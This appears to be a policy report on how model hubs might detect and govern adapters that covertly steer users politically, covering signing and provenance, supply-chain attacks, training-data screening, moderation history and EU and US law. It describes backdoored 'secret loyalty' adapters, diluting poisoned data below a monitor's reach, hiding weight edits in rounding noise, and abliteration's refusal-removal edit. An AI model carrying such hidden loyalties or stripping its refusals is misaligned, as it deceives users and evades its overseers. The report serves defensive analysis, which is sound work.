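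Pradhan and colleagues found that Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral, followed the user's opinion almost perfectly on policy questions. A probe of the model's internal activity could still identify which side it chose when forced to pick, with 88% accuracy compared with a baseline of 53%. A hub might build such a probe on the base model, then check whether an adapter had moved the model to the other side on particular issues. But Pradhan and colleagues tested only unmodified models, and an adapter might change the internal activity enough to make the probe unreliable.

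## What do signatures and provenance records prove?

A valid signature shows which account published an adapter and that the files haven't changed since. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of who produced a file, from what inputs and by what process. Neither shows whether the adapter favours a politician, and someone who trained it to do so could sign it and describe the process accurately. These records would be more useful against political steering if they linked to the training data, because reviewers could read it without having to guess what to ask the model.

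### How signing works

Signing a model takes four steps:

1. A program calculates a hash for every file and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
2. It signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key.
3. A certificate ties the key to an identity, such as an email address or a hub account.
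4. The program records the signature in a public log.

An adapter's manifest would list a hash for each of its weight file, configuration file and model card. If someone changes a single weight, the weight file no longer matches its hash in the manifest. If they also update the hash, the manifest no longer matches the signature.

Sigstore, an open-source project, handles the last two steps. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), it uses a public log named Rekor and temporary keys tied to an existing online identity, so signers don't have to protect a long-term key. OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, is the standard file format for model signatures. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it works with Sigstore, company certificates or plain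 keys, and that one signature can cover datasets as well as weights.

To check a Sigstore signature, the user has to enter the identity of the signer they expect. This check would have exposed PoisonGPT to anyone who expected a signature from EleutherAI. It doesn't help someone who downloads a stranger's adapter, because they have no expected signer to enter.

### What a provenance attestation adds

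Most provenance attestations use a standard format called an in-toto statement, which contains a file's name, its hash and a claim about it. In GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023), the example file is version 1.2.0 of an npm package, and the claim is about its source repository and build instructions.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades the process behind such claims. At Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from influencing one another or accessing its signing key.

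| Question about an adapter | Signature | Provenance attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: which account published it? | Yes | Usually, along with the service that built it |
| Integrity: has anyone changed it since? | Yes | Yes |
| Process: how did the publisher make it? | No | Yes, as far as the service could observe |
| Intent: what did the publisher want it to do? | No | No |
| Behaviour: what will it write? | No | No |

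Google (2025) says model signing is meant to let users verify that an application's model is exactly the one its developers created. A steered adapter would pass this check. A detailed attestation for Lamerton and Roger's adapter could correctly name the Qwen-2.5 base model, the training program and the hash of the file with 60,237 conversations. That record would not reveal the loyalty unless someone also read the conversations.

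A signature also stops applying when someone merges or quantizes the model, because the hash changes. Whoever converts the model can sign the result, but that signature doesn't show that they converted it faithfully. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. In 148, the inputs needed to repeat the conversion were available, but none recorded the software environment in enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the file exactly.

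### How many publishers use them

Provenance attestations are common among popular npm packages but rare across package registries. Santos-Grueiro found them on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, but sampled only packages with at least four releases since April 2024. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) did not require regular releases. It examined the latest release of packages on npm, PyPI and two other registries, and found attestations on 2.0% to 6.6% of them, depending on the registry.

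According to PyPI, 17% of its uploads in 2025 had an attestation. More than 20% came through trusted publishing, in which a build service uploads a release with a temporary credential instead of a stored password or key.

On model hubs, the clearest examples are companies that sign their own models:

- NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 (NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*).
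- The Canadian company Cohere signs all its Command models on Hugging Face (Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025)).
- Kaggle, Google's data-science site, has tried signing models automatically when people upload them (OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025)).

Hugging Face also lets users sign individual changes to a repository with GPG, an older system in which they manage their own keys. It marks changes with valid signatures as "Verified". Anyone allowed to edit a repository can put another person's name on an unsigned change, as Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* illustrates with Elon Musk's name. There seems to be no public count of signed models on the site. The company examples are probably a poor guide to adapters, since many adapters come from individuals.

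### The Ultralytics attack

The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a popular Python library for AI, shows how attestations can help investigators without protecting users. The library has almost 60 million downloads, according to Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*. An attacker published four malicious versions on PyPI, the first of which downloaded a cryptocurrency miner.

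| | First round, 4–5 December | Second round, 7 December |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 |
| Route to PyPI | The project's own automated build | An old upload token |
| Attestation | Valid | None |
| Clue for investigators | The malicious code entered through the source or the build | The release had bypassed the usual process |

In the first round, the attacker tampered with the build's cache, a store of files that builds reuse to save time. The project's workflow then built the malicious code into the package and published it with a valid attestation. The first version stayed up for about 12 hours. The second appeared three and a half hours after the first was removed and stayed up for an hour, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

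The attestations were accurate, because the project's workflow had built those packages. They didn't stop anyone from installing the miner, but they narrowed the investigation to the source code and the build. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that staff could tell from the attestations and Sigstore's log that the attacker had not used an upload token. Staff later traced the attack to the cache.

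In the second round, the attacker used a token that was still valid, possibly left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing. The missing attestations and the lack of matching activity in the source repository revealed the change of method.

A package installer could use the same clue. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has an optional rule that rejects a release with weaker provenance than an earlier one. When Santos-Grueiro applied an equivalent rule to the Ultralytics releases, it flagged both versions from the second round and no legitimate release within 90 days of the attack. Across 12 attacks with stolen credentials, the rule flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding provenance.

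The rule also blocks releases from some honest publishers. In live tests, pnpm blocked the latest version of 1.6% of popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones, mostly because a maintainer had published a fix for an older version by hand. The rule would be even less useful for adapters, because it compares each release with earlier ones and a steered adapter may have only one release.

### Malicious packages with valid provenance in 2026

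InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that on 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript tools, in six minutes, and that all the versions had valid provenance.

The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, which triggered an automated workflow that ran the attacker's code with the project's permissions. The code planted files in a cache that the release workflow later used. When that workflow ran, the planted code took a signing credential from the computer's memory and used it to publish the packages. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, workflow and build service.

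SLSA (2026), the project behind the framework, says that npm's built-in provenance reaches Build Level 2 and that a service meeting Level 3 would have prevented the cache tampering. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, so a simpler check, an alert for releases from failed runs, could have exposed the attack within minutes and might have limited the damage.

Build isolation would probably not have stopped another attack three weeks later. On 1 June, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to insert malicious code without review, then had Red Hat's own workflows build and publish it. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, counted at least 32 affected packages, with about 80,000 combined weekly downloads. The provenance was again valid, because the official workflow had built the packages from code that was already malicious. SLSA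 also has requirements for source code, including a record of whether anyone reviewed a change. A buyer who insisted on that record might have rejected these packages.

In security advisories published between April 2023 and September 2026, Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had released through a project's own trusted publisher.

Someone who uploads a steered adapter from their own account doesn't have to break into anything. They could satisfy Level 3, have a colleague approve every change and still publish an adapter that favours their chosen politician.

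### What a stronger record would need

A stronger record would disclose the training data and show that this data produced the adapter. The OpenSSF format doesn't yet have standard fields for this, but Maruseac and colleagues say OpenSSF is working to add information about training-data sources and hardware.

A dataset's hash lets someone who has the dataset confirm that it is the right one, but doesn't reveal what it contains. Even if the uploader publishes a dataset, they could have trained the adapter on slanted conversations and published harmless ones instead. To rule this out, someone has to repeat the training or have reliable evidence of the original run.

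#### Repeating the training

To repeat a training run, a hub would need the exact base model, data, program, software versions, settings and random seed. Ordinary software is simpler to rebuild, but even that often fails. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from public information. Depending on the registry, 53% to 87% of the rebuilds that finished matched the published package, even with harmless differences such as dates ignored. Using recorded provenance raised the share of all sampled packages they could verify by at most 3.6 percentage points. The most common cause of the mismatches they analysed was a different version of a build tool or another package.

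Rounding adds a further difficulty, because computers that do the same arithmetic in slightly different ways can get different last digits. Liu and Tsai encountered this when they tried to reproduce quantized files from four Hugging Face repositories. With only the disclosed information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the main format they tested. After they worked out two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. Training would probably be harder to reproduce than quantization, because each of its thousands of steps starts from the rounded result of the one before.

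A hub could accept a close match instead of an exact one, but some tampering could then go undetected. Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could hide changes to as many as 0.2% of a model's weights among harmless rounding differences by spreading the changes evenly, and that a targeted change could escape their statistical test altogether.

Comparing behaviour may be more practical. The hub could train several copies of the adapter on the disclosed data, then ask the copies and the uploaded version the same political questions. The copies would serve as matching controls, which are normally missing when testing a stranger's adapter. If the uploaded adapter favoured a party more strongly than the copies did, the uploader probably left something out of the disclosure. A hub could afford this for a few suspicious adapters but probably not for all 225,716.

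#### Hardware attestation

Special hardware could provide evidence of how an adapter was trained without a second training run. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program it ran and on which inputs. If it signed the hashes of the base model, training program, dataset and finished adapter, the uploader could not substitute a harmless dataset afterwards. The hub would have to trust the hardware's maker, and the uploader would need access to a machine with this hardware.

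Both methods only connect an adapter to its data, so somebody still has to examine the data. Repeating a training run on slanted conversations would produce another slanted adapter. Liu and Tsai make the same point about quantization, where a faithful conversion of backdoored weights reproduces the backdoor and passes every check.

### Reading the training data

A language model can do some of this reading. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Claude Haiku 4.5 monitored the data by rating 100 conversations from each mix, with 5 as the most concerning. The table gives fuller results from this test.

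| Share of loyalty data in the mix | Loyalty conversations expected among 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Loyalty conversations among them | Ordinary conversations among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 (71%) | 2 |
| 6.25% | About 6 | 5 | 3 (60%) | 2 |
| 3.125% | About 3 | 3 | 1 (33%) | 2 |

The monitor's precision fell as the loyalty data became rarer, seemingly mainly because there was less to find. In each sample, it gave the top rating to two ordinary conversations and to roughly a third to a half of the expected number of loyalty conversations. These numbers are too small to give reliable rates.

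A hub would have to sample far more than 100 conversations if an attacker diluted the loyalty data further. Suppose loyalty data makes up 0.1% of a dataset, and the monitor flags 40% of it along with 2% of ordinary conversations. A sample of 100 would have only a 4% chance of yielding a correct flag. To reach 95%, the hub would need to sample about 7,500 conversations, and a reviewer would have to sort through about 150 false alarms to find, on average, three real examples. That is still manageable for one suspicious adapter, because a reviewer can judge a flagged conversation by reading it.

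Milder steering would be harder to spot. Lamerton and Roger's conversations encourage violence, which a monitor can recognise in a single example. A conversation that calls one party's tax plan "sensible" would seem harmless on its own, so the monitor would have to compare how the whole dataset treats each party, much as a tester compares answers to paired questions. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that filtering training data can miss covert influence, so the adapter itself still needs testing even if the dataset looks clean.

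### Costs for hobbyists and anonymous uploaders

Signing doesn't have to be much work for uploaders. According to OpenSSF, people in the Kaggle prototype used the normal upload tools while the hub signed their models in the background. Similarly, PyPI projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool get attestations automatically and have no keys to manage, as Sigstore notes.

Publishers may have to do more to prove how a file was made. When PyPI introduced attestations, a commenter in the forum thread *PyPI now supports digital attestations* complained that even the manual method required GitHub's build service, which was impractical for projects hosted elsewhere. PyPI has since added support for more services. A similar rule for adapters might accept only training runs on a few approved cloud platforms, excluding people who train on a gaming PC at home.

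Provenance records also depend on the source repository staying available. npm displays an error when it can no longer find a package's source repository, for example because the owner has deleted it or made it private (npm's *Viewing package provenance*). Hobbyists could break their adapters' provenance in the same way when they tidy up old repositories.

The effect on anonymity depends on which identity the signature contains. Someone who signs with a personal email address may reveal it permanently in a public log. The Kaggle design uses the uploader's hub account instead, so a person could sign under a pseudonym. The signatures would still show that two adapters came from the same account, but not who owns it. Requiring legal names would give investigators more information, but it could endanger people who share adapters that discuss subjects their government censors. A state or company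 that wanted to steer users could still pay someone to upload the adapter under their real name.

Disclosing training data could be riskier for uploaders than signing. A hobbyist may have trained on private messages or copyrighted books, and a small company on its customers' support requests. They could show the data only to the hub, but the hub would have to protect it and outsiders could not check the hub's conclusions. An attacker could also cite privacy as a reason to withhold the data. A refusal would be weak evidence of steering because many honest uploaders would have the same reason.

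## How have hubs moderated disputed models, and what does the law ask of them?

Hubs have mostly removed disputed models after journalists, payment companies or users complained, and they have often left similar ones up. European Union and United States law largely allows this, because neither gives hubs a general duty to search for harmful uploads. Hugging Face has no rule that expressly requires uploaders to disclose a political slant.

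### Two political disputes at Hugging Face

In June 2022, Hugging Face had to decide what to do about GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from the politics board of the forum 4chan. Kilcher had also let the model post there, and in *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, KCramer asked why he had allowed it to write more than 30,000 unfiltered posts.

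Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied that the company had decided after much debate to keep the model. The company required the model card and Kilcher's video to warn about the model's problems, and it no longer let visitors try the model on its page. Delangue argued that researchers could learn from the model how such training data affects a model. The model had also beaten GPT-3 on a truthfulness test, which suggested a weakness in the test.

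Users objected that people had already downloaded GPT-4chan more than a thousand times and could use it to automate harassment. Hugging Face then quickly released a feature that restricts who can download a model, and applied it to GPT-4chan. When one user could no longer load the model, another linked to a copy on the Internet Archive. Hugging Face later disabled the original completely. According to The Gradient, hundreds of people signed a statement condemning the model's deployment.

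The other dispute, in late 2023, is the closest precedent for a rule about politics. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company took down several models that imitated the Chinese president singing, but left up similar models of Joe Biden. A co-founder who removed one of the Xi models said that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the software used to make it, and that impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own terms.

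Both reasons apply equally to Biden. Hugging Face had confirmed only weeks earlier that China was blocking its site, so people could suspect it of trying to please the Chinese government. There could be a more innocent explanation, such as nobody having reported the Biden models. But a hub will find it hard to rebut such suspicions if it enforces a political rule case by case.

### Adapters that imitate real people

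Far more evidence comes from adapters for image generators. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads in total. LoRA adapters made up 80% of the models. Uploaders reported needing as few as 20 pictures of a person to train one, and training took 15 minutes, according to a tutorial.

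Hawkins and colleagues also labelled 15,349 versions of two popular families of image generator by hand. They found 1,884 models of identifiable people on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face, and 96% of these models were of women. At the time, Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people represented, while Civitai mainly restricted the example pictures on a model's page. An uploader on Civitai could therefore share an adapter capable of making sexual images of a real person, as long as the example pictures were not sexual.

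The stricter rule may have kept some uploaders away from Hugging Face, but it did not lead the company to remove the 197 models. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the company's enforcement might be reactive.

Civitai announced a ban on models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the site deleted at least 50,000 models, and that users soon re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The users coordinated on Discord and shared a program that copied models in batches.

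The copies had names such as "LORA" and "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. Users instead went to a separate website, where they could enter a model's old name, address or hash and get a link to the copy. 404 Media found the copies this way, using two University of Zurich researchers' list of deleted models. Hugging Face could have compared the hashes on that list with those of its own files.

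Hugging Face did act on some later complaints. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user had uploaded more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude images of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. The filenames identified the pornographic image generator each adapter worked with. Hugging Face had removed some similar adapters after press investigations the year before, but many others remained, and most of the users Transformer had identified then still seemed to have accounts.

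Researchers and politicians soon put more pressure on Hugging Face. The non-profit AI Forensics gave the site's nine most popular image-editing applications an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked them to make her topless. Seven complied, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. On 30 July, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Delangue to ask what immediate and long-term steps the company would take.

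AI Forensics needed only one prompt per application to expose the problem because anyone can see whether the resulting picture breaks the rule, but no single prompt would expose political steering as clearly.

### Models that no longer refuse

Hugging Face has been less consistent with models whose makers have removed their refusals. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, describes the most popular method, called abliteration. It rests on a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely determines whether it refuses a request. Someone can find this direction by comparing the model's activity on harmful and harmless requests. If r is the direction, written as a column of length one, the edit to each matrix that writes to the model's internal activity is

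W' = W − r(rᵀW)

This removes whatever the matrix would have added along r. The subtracted part has rank one, so a small adapter could make the same change. Unlike a hidden loyalty, the result is easy to check, because a tester only has to ask for something the base model refuses.

In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had tags for this kind of change, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In early October, the company removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name ended in "abliterated-for-offensive-cyber". The same uploader's other abliterated version of GLM-5.3, whose name lacked that ending, stayed up.

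The name alone can't explain the decision, because another user's GLM-5.3 derivative, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", also stayed up. Its makers said they had tested it by generating working ransomware and programs that record keystrokes. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

### Why these habits would miss covert steering

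In most of these cases, someone outside the hub found the models, usually through a tag, filename or description that revealed their purpose, and complained. Someone who wants an adapter to steer users covertly would avoid such labels. Avoiding them worked well for the re-uploaded celebrity models, even though hundreds of people knew what the files were. But users needed a public index to find those models, and journalists could also use it. A steered adapter doesn't need an index, because its users are looking for a general assistant.

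Outside pressure also depends on victims or customers who object. Payment companies did not want to be associated with sexual images of real people, and the women in those images can recognise themselves. Covert political steering rarely has such obvious complainants.

Civitai's record on child abuse material shows that a hub can do more. The company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for such material and removing about 5 to 10 models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for producing photorealistic pictures of minors. This suggests that proactive enforcement can work when the rule is clear and nearly everyone supports it, but a rule against political slant meets neither condition.

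Removal has worked least well when users wanted to keep the models. Within about two months, up to a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted had reappeared on Hugging Face. Supporters of a steered adapter could also re-upload it after removal, as long as one person had saved a copy.

### What Hugging Face's rules cover

*Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record kept by the terms-archiving service ConductAtlas, dates the current policy to 10 April 2025 and shows no change as of its last check in October 2026. The policy has probably become looser on models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues quoted a general ban on publishing content without the consent of the people it represents, but 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people in July 2025.

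None of the rules mentions undisclosed political behaviour. The relevant ones are these:

| Wording in the policy | Could it cover a steered adapter? |
|---|---|
| "intentionally deceptive Content", with "disinformation" and "inauthentic behavior" among the examples | Probably, if the uploader knowingly hides the slant |
| "Terrorist Content or Content that glorifies violence" | Perhaps, if the adapter encourages violence as Lamerton and Roger's does |
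| "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" | No, because political steering doesn't attack a computer |

The ban on deceptive content is the best fit, but it depends on intent, so it might not cover someone who merges an openly socialist adapter into a chatbot and carelessly omits the notice. It is also unclear what has to be deceptive. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* define content as material that people post, display or access on the site, which covers the adapter file and its card. Answers the model later generates on a user's own computer don't clearly count. A hub would do better to treat the mismatch between the card and the model's behaviour as the deception.

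According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face's policy also lets the company moderate content not on its list, case by case, as machine learning develops. The company could therefore remove a steered adapter, but uploaders cannot know in advance which adapters it would remove.

GitHub, which hosts code and some models, has a more explicit policy, prohibiting content that presents "a distorted view of reality" if it is likely to harm the public or interfere with people's participation in a free society. A GitHub employee explained in a public discussion that uncensored models for research were acceptable, but projects made specifically to generate disinformation were not (GitHub). This rule would fit an adapter that gives false polling dates, but would be harder to apply to one that selectively omits true information, such as a politician's scandals.

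After reviewing a report, Hugging Face has milder options than removal. According to ConductAtlas, it can request changes to the content, lower its ranking or add a warning tag, as well as remove it or suspend the account. For an undisclosed slant, a request to correct the model card would often be enough.

Hugging Face's reporting system is awkward for political complaints. According to its *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. Other users can then check the evidence, but the uploader learns of the complaint immediately and supporters of both sides can join in. PyPI's private reports from trusted researchers avoid this problem.

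### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

A much larger company may soon make these decisions. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Hale (2026), in *'The planets aligned'*, covered the confirmed deal four days later. There seems to be no public announcement that the sale has closed, although Stokel-Walker called it a purchase in November.

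Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's hardware. These promises matter for moderation because Nvidia publishes its own models. If Hugging Face removed a rival's model for political bias, people would ask whether the motive was commercial. Nvidia also depends on governments for permission to export its chips, so it may be more sensitive to a minister's complaint than an independent hub would be. Both concerns are reasons to prefer rules that outsiders can check, though neither is evidence of biased moderation.

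### The case for leaving models up

Hugging Face has defended light moderation since long before the sale. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) stressed consent and cooperation between users, with staff "intervening only when necessary". Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* argues that open development spreads power and lets many people examine possible harms, while admitting that this approach gives up some control over risk.

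This argument is stronger for political steering than for sexual deepfakes. Researchers need steered models to test detectors, and a hub that removed all such models would also remove xero91's adapters and their controls. Outsiders can compare an open-weight model with its base, which they can't do with a company's private chatbot. But the comparison helps only if somebody makes it, which is unlikely for most adapters.

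Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a popular tool for removing models' refusals, regards the refusals of large companies' models as censorship. He told Stokel-Walker that removing them simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, felt "a bit torn" about whether hubs should host the resulting models.

In July 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, safeguards on commercial models blocked the company's investigators from analysing the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attacker was not bound by any usage policy. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

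Broad bans can also remove legitimate political speech. Two of the Civitai models that reappeared on Hugging Face imitated Vladimir Putin, and 404 Media notes that people might use them for satire. The possibility of satire is a good reason not to ban political models, but it doesn't justify hiding a model's politics from its users.

### European law

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to all hosting services since February 2024. A host is not liable for illegal content that it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it does. Hugging Face also has to meet the law's duties for online platforms. The law exempts firms from these duties if they have fewer than 50 staff and turnover of no more than €10 million, but Transformer reports that Hugging Face's annualised revenue has passed $100 million.

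| Part of the act | What it means for a hub | Effect on a politically steered adapter |
|---|---|---|
| No general monitoring (Article 8) | Authorities can't require it to search everything it hosts | The hub may screen adapters but doesn't have to |
| Notice and action (Article 16) | It must let people report illegal content and decide on their reports promptly | Small, unless the adapter breaks a specific law |
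| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | It must tell the uploader which law or rule an upload broke, and on what facts | A suspicious score is not enough |
| Appeals (Articles 20 and 21) | It must consider complaints for six months, and uploaders can also go to a certified outside body | Somebody else must be able to check the evidence |
| Fair enforcement (Article 14) | It must apply its own terms objectively and proportionately | Similar slants need similar treatment |

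Favouring a party is usually legal, so most covert steering would not count as illegal content. The act would therefore regulate how a hub removes a steered adapter more than it would require removal. A set of paired questions and answers would be much better evidence for removing an adapter than a score from a weight-only detector.

Very large platforms, which average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess risks to elections and public debate and take steps to reduce them. Huang puts Hugging Face's users at more than 18 million worldwide, so Hugging Face is probably below the threshold, though visitors without accounts can count too.

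The EU's regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, comes closer to addressing the problem. It requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. It covers messages for a political actor, as well as messages designed to influence a vote or legislation if somebody paid for them or produced them as part of a campaign. If a party paid a developer to make a chatbot praise it, the chatbot's answers might qualify. Whether an adapter file would count as a message is unclear, since it produces no text until somebody runs it. The regulation also excludes opinions people express in a personal capacity, so it probably would not cover a volunteer who trains an adapter out of conviction.

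The AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if those techniques materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The ban also applies to open-source systems. An adapter that encourages extreme users to commit violence might meet these conditions, but one that moved opinion by 1 percentage point, as covert argument did in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, probably would not.

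The act also distinguishes between a model and the system that people use. An adapter on a hub is only a component, so the ban would more naturally apply to the company that builds a chatbot with it, which may not know that the adapter is slanted.

The EU's AI Act classes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. Their makers will have to manage risks and keep technical records, but the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027. The duties depend on a system's intended purpose, which somebody steering users covertly would not declare.

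Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model can take on the duties of a model provider, but an ordinary adapter falls far below the threshold. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, this normally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Alibaba trained Qwen 2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the threshold for fine-tuning it would be roughly 6 trillion tokens. If Lamerton and Roger's 60,237 conversations averaged 1,000 tokens each, one pass through them would use about 60 million tokens, or one hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

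AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes an amendment to the AI Act that bans systems for creating sexual images of people without their consent, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this. Parliament approved the amendment in June 2026, with effect from 2 December. The EU has no equivalent ban on undisclosed political behaviour. The AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, but it does not require them to disclose whose interests they serve.

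### American law

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives American hubs even more freedom. It prevents courts from treating a host as the publisher of information someone else provided. It also protects a host that acts in good faith to remove material it considers objectionable. A voter who felt misled by a stranger's adapter would therefore have little chance of winning a case against the hub, as would an uploader who sued over a removal.

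The protection has exceptions, including for federal crimes and intellectual property. It is also less certain when the hub runs the model itself, because the hub's computers then generate the text from the uploader's weights. Courts have not settled whether that makes the hub partly responsible for the text.

Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The requirement covers the images but not the adapters that make them. Transformer noted in June that neither the United States nor Britain had yet explicitly banned distributing these tools, although a British ban had become law but had not yet been implemented.

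The First Amendment restricts what the government can order, but not what a private hub chooses to host. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of other people's posts as the platform's own expression. A law banning politically slanted models would probably fail, because courts are most suspicious of laws that single out political speech. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive election content. One required large platforms to remove or label such content, and the judge ruled that Section 230 overrode it.

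Courts have been more willing to uphold laws that require disclosure, at least for elections. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on political spending by companies but upheld disclosure rules for election advertising by eight votes to one. But in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it protected a woman's right to hand out anonymous leaflets. A law requiring uploaders to state an adapter's slant would therefore be easier to defend than one requiring them to give their names, though a court might reject either.

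The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who try to influence the American public on behalf of a foreign government or political party to register and to label their material. Someone who trained an adapter at a foreign ministry's request could have to do both. These duties fall on that person, and the hub has no obligation to discover the arrangement.

American politicians have focused on where models come from. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the chairs called the trend a security risk. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing more American open models.

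This is advice, not law, and it would be a poor way to find steered adapters. Qwen models alone account for 42% of the adapters in Hugging Face's derivatives table. A rule based on origin would exclude all of these from the affected work, including an American hospital's harmless adapter for medical notes, but would allow an adapter that made Meta's Llama favour Russia. Checking adapters would not settle the chairs' separate concern about the base models themselves.

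### Why disclosure is easier to defend than a political rule

A hub that bans certain political content has to decide which views are acceptable. Under a disclosure rule, it only has to check whether any clear slant an adapter adds is disclosed on its page. Suppose one adapter favours the government, another favours the opposition, and both shift the model's answers by the same amount. If both are listed only as a "general assistant", both uploaders must disclose the slant or lose the listing, and both adapters can stay if the slant is disclosed.

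Outsiders can also test whether a hub applies such a rule fairly. They could take the evidence from a decision, swap the names of the parties, and ask a reviewer who doesn't know the original outcome to decide again. A different result would suggest bias. They would learn less from counting removals on each side, because one side may have uploaded more steered adapters.

Governments have used disclosure rules for political messages they don't want to ban, as the EU does with political advertising. A July 2025 order by President Trump applied a similar idea to language models that federal agencies buy. Under the order, developers should not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The visibility test could apply to any party's views, but the order also singles out one side's ideas by criticising diversity, equity and inclusion as a harmful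 ideology.

The simplest of several good objections to disclosure rules is that attackers will lie, as OpenSourceMalware pointed out about npm's declarations. But once a hub has detected an adapter's slant, the false disclosure gives it a reason to act that doesn't depend on anyone's politics.

Disclosure rules also need a reference point for measuring slant. If it is the base model, Perplexity would have to declare the political change it made in R1 1776, but DeepSeek would not have to declare the censorship in the original. If it is neutrality, the hub would have to define a neutral answer. Comparing with the base model is more practical for adapters, but hubs should say that a declaration describes a change and doesn't mean the base model was fair.

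Honest uploaders may not know that their adapters have a political slant. Training on a company's customer emails could shift political answers by accident, and few hobbyists would have the means to test for it. A workable rule would require uploaders to disclose any slant they intended or know about, and let them correct the model card if someone finds one they missed. If honest mistakes carried no penalty, uploaders would also have less reason to paste "may contain political bias" on every model card, which would be too vague to help users. A useful disclosure would specify the subject and the side the adapter favours.

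In a country that imprisons its critics, accurately labeling an adapter as critical of the government could endanger its uploader, even if they use a pseudonym. A hub could let such uploaders describe the change in general terms, for instance as answering questions that the base model avoids, but a state-backed uploader could exploit the same exception.

The rule would raise civil-liberties concerns if the government imposed it. The social media company X challenged a California law that made large platforms report how they moderate categories such as extremism and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that the reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced a company to express opinions on controversial subjects. An uploader could object on the same grounds to being required to call an adapter "biased". A hub can avoid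 this legal problem by adopting the rule voluntarily. It could also limit the dispute by asking uploaders to describe how the adapter changes the model instead of judging whether the change is biased.

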